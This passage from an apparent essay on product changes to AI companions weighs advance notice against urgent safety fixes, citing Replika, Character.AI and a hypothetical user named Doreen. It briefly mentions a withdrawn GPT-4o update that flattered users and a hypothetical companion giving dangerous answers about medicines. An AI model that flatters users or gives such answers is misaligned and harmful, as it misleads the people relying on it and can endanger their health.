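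Knox and colleagues suggest insurance that pays to keep the necessary computers running, or a contract that requires the company to publish its code. Published code might help a skilled parent with a Moxie, but it would help Doreen only if somebody ran it for her.

### When the change is a safety measure

Notice is a poor idea if the old version is dangerous enough. Since half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues found had a safety or legal reason, companies will often have to choose between preparing users and acting at once. A rough way to compare the two is

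longest delay worth accepting = harms that preparation would prevent ÷ harms per day while the old version runs

Suppose a sudden change would seriously harm three people, and preparing for it well would reduce that to one. If the old version seriously harms two people a week, the company should wait no more than a week, because a longer delay would harm more people than the preparation spares. If the old version harms one person every two months, a delay of up to four months could be worthwhile. A company will rarely know these numbers well, and it may be tempted to exaggerate the harm of a change that would cost it money.

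A company can often stop a dangerous use immediately and still give other users notice before it changes the service for them. Replika could have blocked minors at once and still warned adults outside Italy before changing their companions. When Character.AI decided in October 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chat, it first limited them to two hours a day and then removed access in late November. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but report that some users called it "absolute hell", so even a gradual change can distress some users.

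A quick withdrawal sometimes does users little harm. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025, because hardly anyone had had time to grow attached to that version.

If the company that runs Doreen's companion discovers one evening that the companion gives dangerous answers about medicines, it should block those answers that night and show the pharmacy's number instead. Doreen can still have her usual evening conversation, and the company can ring her in the morning to explain.
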